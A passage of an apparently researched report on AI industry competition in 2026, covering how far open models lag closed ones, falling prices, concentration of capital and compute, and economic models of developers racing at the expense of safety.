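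Newer results in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months on cybersecurity and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

| Source | Comparison | Period or model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed, ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
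| Epoch AI | Chinese and American, ECI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | Open and closed, overall | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed, public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed, private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI | Open and closed, cyber | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
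| AISI | Open and closed, cyber | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed, cyber | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed, furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |

These figures don't clearly show whether followers are getting closer. AISI found a shrinking lag on cybersecurity, while the WeirdML team found that the lag had been growing since January 2025. Epoch AI's averages for the lag rose by a month. The studies use different tests, and a single strong release can change the result. In all of them, followers are months behind rather than years.

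First place changes even faster. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch AI's finding that the top position on the ECI changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median model stayed there for about seven weeks. This is good evidence that no single model had a secure lead, but weaker evidence that no company did, because OpenAI, for example, could lose first place with one model and regain it with the next. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, so the turnover has been among a small group of American developers.

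### What the measurements miss

These comparisons include only models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI acknowledges that leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models, so its figures may understate the gap if leaders hold models back longer than followers do.

Benchmarks also have a ceiling. Once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, a follower can appear to catch up while the leader keeps improving in ways the test can't measure. Combining many benchmarks of different difficulty, as the ECI does, reduces the problem as long as some of them are still hard for the leader.

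The lag figures also measure only leads that rivals have already closed. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had observed. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. GLM-5.2 had matched only models from before those jumps, and AISI warns that this result doesn't predict whether open models will make similar jumps. AISI and CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was the strongest open model on offensive cyber tasks but was far behind the leading American models.

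People who doubted that open models would catch up have been wrong before. When no open model was close to GPT-4, a speaker in ChinaTalk's *What it takes to compete in AI* said that the closed models were well ahead and the gap was widening. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on WeirdML, found that an open model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, took more than a year to match GPT-4. But the first really capable open reasoning model came out only four months after o1-preview.

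Copying could become harder if leaders stopped releasing their best models. Followers would lose their most useful shortcut, because they couldn't distil those models and might not even know they existed, though staff could still take ideas elsewhere. But a leader that withheld its best model would lose sales, and the secrecy would achieve little if a competitor then released something similar.

A short lag can also hide a large gap in capability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after only 3.4 months. GLM-5.2 scored 51 points, but the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Epoch AI's figures don't clearly show the gap in points growing. The average gap was about 7 ECI points up to October 2025 and 8 in early 2026, but the 90% confidence interval for the later figure is 7 to 11.

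The gap might still grow. Ho suspects that Chinese developers have kept up because their shortage of compute has stayed roughly constant. But American companies are now building much larger data centres, while export controls limit China's supply of chips. He thinks the US–China gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. He also expects leaders to benefit more from using their own models in AI research.

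### Falling prices

A leader can charge a high price for a new capability only until someone else offers it. In early 2025, R1 rivalled o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI. In newer tests by AISI, on tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek's V4-Pro at $0.28. Claude Opus 4.6 cost only about 2.5 times as much as GLM-5.2 ($15.17 against $6.12). AISI's figures use advertised prices and exclude the tasks on which the cheaper model was less reliable.

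Cottier and colleagues (2025) looked at a longer period in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*. They estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50. Even the slowest decline would cut the price of a $90 task to $10 in a year.

For many customers, a cheap model a few months behind the frontier is good enough. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that the five most used models on OpenRouter in July 2026 were all open-weight and Chinese. Ho points out that OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market, because most people who use Claude probably don't go through it.

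Even when prices are falling, a leader can earn a great deal before its rivals catch up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026). Anthropic can spend some of that money on its next model. In Sytsma's terms, this is the loop from income to hardware. A series of short leads could keep it going if each is profitable enough.

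### Why adoption may matter more than invention

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think even a lasting lead in models would matter less than it seems. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. After a method is invented, companies have to build useful products, people have to adopt them, and organisations and laws have to change before the whole economy benefits.

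Electric power shows why adoption takes so long. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they rearranged the whole factory around electricity, which required new buildings, new ways of organising work and workers with new skills. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially in fields such as medicine where mistakes are dangerous. If adoption takes decades, rivals have plenty of time to close a lead of several months. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling.

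The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about countries. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a general-purpose technology, one with uses throughout the economy, helps a country rise mainly through wide adoption. This challenges the common theory that countries rise by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in important parts of the chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this largely to the spread of machine tools and standardised manufacturing across American industry, helped by the broad training of mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and parts of the semiconductor industry, but the United States used computers more widely and stayed ahead.

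On this view, a country that buys or copies AI models could still gain more from AI than the country that invented them. Cheap open models make this easier, but they are available to everyone, so China doesn't necessarily gain the most from the models its companies publish. Each country still needs people who can apply them.

Davidson and Sytsma would answer that AGI is different because it supplies its own skilled workers. An AI that could do any job might redesign a factory without waiting for a generation of engineers to learn how. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will escape the usual limits so easily, because organisations still have to test it, trust it and get permission to use it. Those limits are much weaker inside a frontier developer, which can use a model for its own research without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt it.

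## The view that power goes to whoever owns the capital and the computing

Some economists and competition scholars think power could concentrate even if no developer keeps a lead. The leading developers buy chips and data-centre capacity from the same few companies, and most need investors who can wait years for a profit. Those suppliers and investors benefit even if first place in the rankings changes every few weeks, because a developer that catches up needs the same computing and capital.

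### Why size lowers a developer's costs

The economist Anton Korinek and the policy researcher Jai Vipra made the economic case in a working paper, *Concentrating Intelligence*. Korinek summarised it around October 2024 in *Neural Network Effects*, an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking. Training a frontier model has a large fixed cost, but answering each request costs little, so a developer's average cost falls as it gains users. The same model can also edit text, write software and help with medical diagnosis, so the training cost is spread across many industries.

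If a developer spends F on training, has N users and pays c to serve each of them, its average cost per user is F/N + c. Suppose two developers have equally good models, and each spends $2 billion a year on training and $10 a year on serving each user. The larger one has 100 million users, so its average cost is $20 + $10 = $30. The smaller one has 10 million users, so its average cost is $200 + $10 = $210. If the larger developer charges $50 a year, it makes $2 billion a year. If the smaller one matches that price, it loses $160 on every user, or $1.6 billion a year.

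The smaller developer can keep going only if someone covers its losses until it has more users. Investors or a parent company with other income might do so. People who hold this view therefore pay more attention to access to capital than to who has the best model.

The advantage shrinks if serving users is expensive. If serving each user costs $200 instead of $10, the average cost per user is $220 for the larger developer and $400 for the smaller one, which is less than twice as much instead of seven times. Models that work on a task for hours use far more compute than early chatbots did, so serving costs may matter more now than when Korinek and Vipra were writing. Copying also helps the smaller developer. If it could train an equal model for a tenth of the price, its average cost in the first example would match the larger developer's $30. Ho guessed that distillation saves less than that.

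Korinek and Vipra also describe a data loop, in which a better model attracts more users, whose data then improve the model. They think this loop, together with customers' reluctance to switch, could tip the market towards monopoly or oligopoly, though they consider network effects weaker for AI models than for social media. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates such a loop at different strengths to find where a competitive oligopoly becomes a winner-takes-all monopoly. Which outcome to expect depends on how much user data improves real models, which a simulation of this kind can't measure.

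### From chips to products

Vertical integration means one company owns several stages of production. In AI, the main stages are chips, cloud computing, models and the products people use. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) maps the links among about 9,700 organisations, using more than 13,000 public documents. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues describe a network rather than a simple chain, because one company can be another's supplier, investor and competitor at once. Their map leaves out deals that no public document mentions.

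Chips are the most concentrated stage, with Nvidia selling most of them and TSMC making nearly all the advanced ones. The next stage, cloud computing, is very expensive to enter. *Off the Rails* (2026), from the investment newsletter Fat Tail Daily, reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have told investors to expect more than $760 billion of capital spending. Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption* cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that US spending on AI data centres will reach $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That would be 3.63% of GDP a year, compared with 2.24% for the railroads between 1870 and 1890.

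Developers' revenue is much smaller. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. This figure comes from the prospectus Anthropic had to publish before its initial public offering (IPO) in November, so it is fairly reliable. The often-quoted figure of more than $65 billion a year by the end of July came from one unnamed Reuters source.

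OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, and its recent revenue figures are less reliable. An unnamed source told Reuters in October that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and that the company expected $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). In September, Axios had reported a figure near $70 billion, also from unnamed sources. The two reports can't both be right unless they define revenue differently.

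Anthropic's prospectus also shows in unusual detail how a developer depends on larger companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic compute, resell Claude to their customers and compete with it. The sums below come mostly from Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*.

| Company | Compute Anthropic has agreed to buy | Investment in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | At least $13 billion, with up to $20 billion more agreed |
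| Google | About $114.5 billion | Up to $40 billion committed |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Took part in a $26 billion share sale in November |

Anthropic has committed more than $500 billion to six partners over a decade, and it must pay much of this whether or not it uses the computing capacity. The buyers in its private share sale in November were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). All seven sell chips, chip manufacturing or computing capacity.

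The cloud companies also earn money when Anthropic sells its models. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's sales went through Amazon's and Google's platforms, which kept about 16 cents of every dollar, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic presents the arrangement as an advantage because it gives the company access to sales networks it could hardly build alone.

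Some of the money moves in a circle. Amazon invests in Anthropic, Anthropic buys computing from Amazon, and Amazon records the purchase as revenue. When Anthropic's valuation rises, Amazon also records a gain on its shares. That gain added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026). Cen and colleagues note that such loops can be a sign of a healthy industry or of anti-competitive behaviour.

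In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, published a report on AI partnerships and investments. According to Sharma, they explained how deals that exchange cloud computing for shares tie the most promising developers to the companies they might otherwise displace. Such deals also make it harder for new cloud companies and independent developers to compete. Sharma advocates antitrust enforcement, and the report is nearly two years old, but Anthropic's own disclosures support part of the concern. Its cloud partners can see its prices and commercial terms, and Anthropic warned investors that relying on so few suppliers could create conflicts of interest and affect its access to compute.

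Owning shares doesn't necessarily bring control. Anthropic's seven founders own about 10% of the company but direct a special share with 50.1% of the votes on key matters, and an independent body elects most of the board. Amazon and Google probably have more influence over Anthropic as suppliers than as shareholders.

### Cursor and Hugging Face

Two events in the summer of 2026 show how a company can use its position at one stage to affect another. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end access to its models for Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, and proposed 12 November as the date. Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, also owns xAI, which develops Grok and competes with OpenAI.

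A product company can evidently lose an important supplier because of who acquires the company. The damage depends on what other models it can use. Other developers sell similar models, and Cognition has shown that a company can build a coding model on open weights. Cursor also now has a parent with its own models and data centres, which an independent start-up in the same position wouldn't have.

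SpaceX has similar power over Anthropic, one of OpenAI's competitors. According to the investment site InterCapital, Anthropic rents capacity at Colossus, SpaceX's data-centre complex, in a deal worth up to $45 billion that either side can end with 90 days' notice.

Nvidia confirmed on 3 September that it was buying Hugging Face, the website where many developers publish and download open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. It promised to leave the site open, as The Next Web reported in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*. The concern is that Nvidia could later make its own chips the easiest way to run models from the site, or see before its competitors which models are becoming popular. It couldn't take back weights that people have already downloaded, and developers could publish elsewhere, though perhaps to a smaller audience.

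### Four ways the market could develop

Gahntz argues in *Who Wins AI?* (2026) that nobody yet knows which stage will collect most of the money. He builds four scenarios by varying how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Companies that make and distribute applications |
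| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Owners of infrastructure, with an opening for application companies |
| Specialized Frontiers | Not in specialised fields | Low | Companies with their own data and close ties to an industry |
| Big AI | No | High | A few frontier developers and large technology companies |

In Generic AI, models become like medicines whose patents have expired. In Brent Crude AI, they are more like oil, which is much the same whoever sells it but is expensive to extract. Gahntz thinks only Big AI would justify the current valuations of frontier developers.

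The market in December 2026 has features of more than one scenario. Cheap open models are good enough for many tasks, which fits Generic AI or Brent Crude AI. But customers still pay much more to use the newest closed models for the hardest work, and the scale of spending on data centres suggests that capital will remain a barrier.

Gahntz finds that compute and chip providers win in all four scenarios. This is the strongest support for the view that ownership matters more than leadership, but he constructed the scenarios himself, and some sceptics disagree. In *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*, Ma (2026) reports that the AI researcher Gary Marcus thinks the large cloud companies could end up like airlines, with high costs, hard competition and thin margins. Suppliers also compete with one another. Anthropic uses chips designed by Amazon, Google and Nvidia, so no single chip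 designer can charge whatever it likes.

### What a bust might do

By late November, chip stocks were about 40% below their June peak, and Anthropic's shares had fallen below the price it had sold them for the week before. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns that a bust like the one that hit the railroads could strengthen the largest companies by letting them absorb their rivals, unless regulators act first.

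U.S. railroads consolidated after the Panic of 1873. J.P. Morgan's syndicate reorganised bankrupt lines, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. When a heavily indebted company fails, whoever has cash can buy its assets cheaply.

"Neoclouds", smaller firms that rent out AI chips, rely heavily on borrowing. The largest, CoreWeave, has $47 billion of debt and expects to pay $1.1 billion in interest in a single quarter, according to Freedom Bunker's *Gensler Warns AI Bubble Will Burst Before 2028* (2026). Gary Gensler, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, predicts that some neoclouds will go bankrupt while the major companies survive. Elon Musk claims that lenders have almost stopped funding companies with no substantial revenue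 outside AI data centres, but that SpaceX could still borrow $40 billion for chips because it has other businesses. Musk stands to gain if smaller competitors fail, but Gensler, who does not, expects the same companies to fail.

The comparison with railroads has limits. AI chips lose value much faster than track, so buying a failed company's data centre might bring less lasting power. Princeton CITP also points out that open-weight models could outlast a bust and let others build on them. A crash could make reform easier. Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, tells Hendrix (2026) in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* that lawmakers should prepare for a crash now so that they don't have to write policy in a hurry.

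### Does this look like monopoly?

Critics reply that a market with several well-funded rivals, falling prices and large losses does not look like a monopoly. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib reject the comparison of AI to railroads and social media. A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. If frontier AI were one, we would expect the leader to pull away from its rivals in price or market share.

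Developers are competing for customers. Over the summer, some offered discounts of up to 75%, according to Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility*. OpenAI has cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors it might cut them further. Customers also have some power. Two of them provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and many large clients have no long-term contract, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*.

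Anthropic's reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 is hard to interpret because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge, caused mainly by the rise in the company's own valuation. Its operating loss for the half was $693 million, and it made its first operating profit, of nearly $1 billion, in the second quarter. Compute and infrastructure cost it about $2 for every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55 cents a year later. We would expect this drop if a developer's average costs fall as it grows, so it partly supports Korinek and Vipra.

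Low prices today could reflect either healthy competition or an early stage of concentration. Korinek compared the market in 2024 to Bertrand competition, in which rivals push prices down to the cost of one more use. At that price nobody recovers the fixed cost of training, so companies with less capital eventually have to leave the market. Persuasion describes the current price war as a bet that the survivors will later earn monopoly profits, as Google did in search.

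A better test would be whether several developers can make steady profits while prices fall, and whether new ones can still enter. Anthropic's one profitable quarter is a start. Even if the critics are right about models, they may be wrong about the rest of the industry. If ten equal developers all rented computing from three cloud companies, the developers would have little power over prices, but the cloud companies might have a great deal.

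### What holders of the view propose

Korinek and Vipra suggest that governments fund computing for universities and smaller developers. This would let people without rich backers do research that companies have no reason to pay for. It would probably not create a new frontier developer, because Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta plan to spend an average of about $190 billion each, which few governments could match. A government would also have to buy its chips from existing suppliers. A programme big enough to compete would give the government itself much more control over AI, which some people would consider worse.

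Access duties would require a company that controls an important input to sell it on fair terms, even to competitors. Ramzanali and Wheeler argue in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* (2026) that whoever controls the infrastructure will determine whether oligopolists or entrepreneurs build the applications that matter. An access duty might have stopped OpenAI from cutting off Cursor. But it could force developers to serve customers who want to distil their models, or to release dangerous capabilities more widely than they think safe. Regulators would have to allow exceptions for security, and a developer could use those exceptions to exclude a rival. Gahntz prefers measures that would help in most of his scenarios, such as making it easier to switch cloud providers and attaching conditions to public spending on AI.

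Sharma wants regulators to make large technology companies unwind their stakes in developers. This would restore some incentive to compete and make it less likely that one company's failure would cause others to fail. But developers have relied on this money. Anthropic's IPO raised about $81 billion, so a leading developer can now find other investors, but a smaller one might not be able to.

Profit-sharing is a way to spread the gains from AI while accepting that a few companies may become extremely rich. The best-known version is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. A company that signs it promises to donate part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large. If the threshold were 1% of world output, for example, the company would owe nothing until it earned more than $1 trillion a year. Signing costs little today, so companies might agree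 to it while they are still unsure who will win.

The same feature makes the promise hard to rely on. A company that rich could move its profits to a subsidiary or fight the contract in court, and by then it might have more influence than the people trying to enforce the contract. Governments could tax the profits without the company's consent, but the money might then stay in one or two countries. A clause that only developers signed would also raise little in Gahntz's Brent Crude scenario, where the profits go to the owners of infrastructure. A company that paid in full would still decide how to use its AI systems.

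## The view that competition makes every developer go faster than it would choose

Competition may also make each developer go faster than it would like, whoever ends up ahead, because no developer can rely on the others to slow down. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), reports that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if their competitors did too.

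A company can slow its own work but not its rivals'. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out that a company that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. They add that investors have invested on the expectation that these companies will move fast. Anthropic, for example, will struggle to meet its compute commitments unless its sales keep growing quickly.

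### Why going faster can pay

Suppose three developers are worth $1 trillion each, and each could finish a month early by taking more risk. Finishing early wins $15 billion of business from the other two, but it adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy all three companies. The extra risk costs each company $10 billion on average. A developer that speeds up alone therefore gains $5 billion, while the other two lose $17.5 billion each.

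Each company does better by speeding up, whatever the others do, so all three speed up. None of them gains any business, and each bears about three extra points of risk, which cost it $30 billion. They would all be better off if none had sped up, but a company that went back to its old speed alone would lose $15 billion of business to avoid $10 billion of risk.

This result comes from the contest for business and from what Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls the hazard externality. The externality is that a developer keeps the whole gain from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds. In the example, it bears a third of the industry's loss. The developer doesn't account for harm to anyone outside the industry.

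### Cutting safety to stay ahead

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

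Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing to another. A team values its own safe AI at 1, a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, so if e is 1, the team considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

When everyone's capability is known, the leader only has to worry about the second-placed team. Let Δ be the gap in capability between them. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). It will let the leader win as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses

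s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1

At an enmity of 0.8, a gap of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. A gap of 0.6 raises the safety level to 0.75 and lowers the chance of disaster to 25%. In this model, a larger lead is therefore safer, and the frequent changes of first place since 2024 would be a bad sign.

More teams make a close race more likely. Suppose enmity is 0.8 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.8. With two teams, the average gap between the top two is about 0.27, and the leader's safety averages 33%. The leader's average safety falls to 25% with three teams and 12.5% with seven.

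More information can also increase the danger. If neither team in this example knew its own capability or its rival's, each would choose a safety level of 50% instead of averaging 33%. Cutting safety always makes a team's own AI more dangerous, and a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead, or by how much, can't tell whether the cut will win the race. A leader that knows its rival is almost level has to cut its safety to almost nothing. It can be safer when it is far ahead, but not by enough to make up for this.

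### Three companies in a takeoff

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, includes a timeline and money, which the 2016 model leaves out. In this model, three companies go through a takeoff that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company uses 5% of its compute for safety research and divides the rest between serving customers and research on more capable models.

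Danger comes from training stronger models and from using them. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both dangers, so going slower can help. A catastrophe at any of the three companies wipes out the value of all three. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. A company that arrives a year before its two rivals, which are level with each other, wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three arrive together.

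Gan compares letting each company choose its own speed with imposing a common rule, which sets the same research share for every company and maximises their total payoff.

| Situation | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
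| Three companies, prize awarded at random | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule allows almost no capability research, but the takeoff still ends in less than six years because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. After 69 months, each company has nearly 3,000 times as much compute as it started with.

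To explain why racing companies go so much faster, Gan uses the "value of a month", V, which is how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative danger. A racing company accepts the delay only if

V ≥ N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly discount rate, or how much value future profits lose with each month of waiting. κ is how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three companies, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule it is r, or 0.25%. A racing company therefore needs 33 times as much safety benefit to accept a month's delay as a company under a common rule does.

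The term N·r includes the hazard externality. Each company bears only a third of the danger it adds, so waiting has to reduce the danger three times as much for the company to benefit from it. The other term represents the contest between the companies.

### Which force matters more

Awarding the prize at random would remove the contest, because speed would no longer help a company win. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction the common rule achieves, so the contest appears to cause almost all of the problem.

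The contest accounts for less of the reduction if the hazard externality is removed first. If each company had to count all the danger from its own research but still competed for the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 33%. Removing the contest as well would provide 39% of the total reduction. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed, including the prize. Gan averages the two orders and attributes 65% of the reduction to the contest. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, which is less than the hazard externality's share.

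One careful company can't do much alone. If it slows to the common rule's 0.06%, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. The rivals' response also depends on how large the prize is compared with what a losing company keeps. If the prize were smaller, they could respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

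Putting more effort into safety also helps less than one might expect. If every company used 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, they would feel safer and speed up by using all the rest for capability research. The chance of catastrophe would still be about 54%. Gan makes the same criticism of the White House accord of September 2026, which deals with safety controls but not speed.

### More companies

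Each extra company in Gan's model is another rival to take the prize from, and its arrival leads each company to take a smaller share of the danger into account. Every newcomer brings its own compute rather than taking a share of a fixed total. The table also assumes that the industry's total danger at a given speed stays the same however many companies there are. If each company added its own danger instead, companies might do less research as their number grew, but the total risk would still rise in the cases Gan calculated.

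In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn (2026) take the other approach, holding the industry's resources fixed and asking what happens when more companies share them. According to Gan, they find that fragmentation moves resources towards speed. More competition can therefore increase the danger even without increasing total compute.

Both results make concentration look safer. With only one company, Gan's formula gives the same 0.25% as the common rule. But none of these models includes the harm a single company could do with its power.

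### Why sharing every finding would slow the race

Gan finds that if every company published its capability findings immediately, open source would slow companies to the same speed as the common rule would. The companies would then share one frontier and none could get ahead, so there would be no contest.

The hazard externality would disappear too. When companies work separately, a company's extra research brings its own arrival forward by the full amount, but it bears only a third of the added danger. If they share everything, its research advances a common frontier to which it contributes only a third of the work, so its benefit from earlier arrival also falls to a third. The company then weighs benefit against danger in the same proportion as if it bore both in full.

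This is much more open than releasing a model's weights, which needn't reveal how the company trained the model or what it has discovered since. If a company publishes its findings three months late, it has a three-month head start, and some of the competition returns. Companies could also keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use whatever the others published. Gan doesn't explain how to make companies share everything, and the danger in Gan's model is AI escaping control rather than people misusing published research.

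### How far to trust the numbers

These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing companies use half their compute for capability research, then chooses the strength of the contest that would make them do so. We can therefore use the model to estimate how strong the contest would have to be if companies raced, but not to find out whether they do.

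The method also fails if the takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, because no strength of contest then leads the companies to choose 50%. When the risk is that low, the companies would go past 50% even without a contest. In surveys, AI researchers typically put the risk at 5% to 10%. Those estimates don't assume a takeoff at full speed, so they aren't directly comparable, but they make the 75% look high.

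The most important condition is that delay makes AI safer. If safety knowledge didn't grow during the takeoff, each extra month would only add time in which something could go wrong. Companies then wouldn't slow down, whether they were racing or following the common rule.

### When companies can respond to each other

The companies in Gan's model choose a research share and keep to it, but real companies can watch their rivals and adjust, which might let them slow down together.

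In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh imagine two companies, each advancing its technology until it decides to stop for good. A company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Advancing the leading technology risks a disaster that ends both companies' profits, and the risk disappears once both have stopped.

If each company can see immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit. Eventually the danger becomes so great that neither company would continue even if its rival stopped. Either one can then stop and expect the other to do the same.

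That limit may still be dangerous. In one of their examples, better technology makes a company's product more valuable and increases its market share. With their illustrative values, the companies would stop at a technology level of about 1.0 if market shares never changed, with a 22% chance of disaster. If market shares depend on technology, they would stop somewhere between 1.9 and 3.5, with a 44% to 78% chance of disaster.

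The limit can disappear if companies are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. Until its rival notices, the company that stops first falls behind, and the danger continues because the rival is still advancing. If they take long enough to notice, both companies may race until disaster is certain. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither company can do better by changing its own plan alone.

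Each company also has little reason to stop first if it thinks its rival may be one that never stops. When companies trust each other moderately, faster detection can make things worse, because each can wait for proof that the other has stopped instead of taking the risk of stopping first. Once detection is fast enough, stopping early becomes possible again.

### Racing and pacing

In Fudenberg and Koh's later model, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), companies can slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a steady speed, and there is danger only when the leading company has gone beyond what safety research can handle. Two companies that are level can race at full speed or advance only as fast as safety research does.

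Let full speed be 1 and the speed of safety research be g. Each unit of progress increases a company's profit at rate α, and each unit of its rival's progress reduces it at rate β. In the simplest case, the danger is a constant λ whenever the leader is ahead of safety. The outcome then depends on the size of λ:

- If λ is less than (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing isn't.
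- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is more than (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. The lower one is the extra profit growth both companies get by racing together instead of pacing together. If the danger is less than that, they prefer to race. The higher one is the extra growth a company gives up, without getting any restraint in return, by slowing down when its rival will race anyway.

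Between the thresholds, both companies would prefer to pace but can end up racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing is 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start, and even that small loss is enough to stop it from slowing down. A credible agreement might solve this coordination problem. Below the lower threshold, an agreement would be harder to keep because each company would prefer to race.

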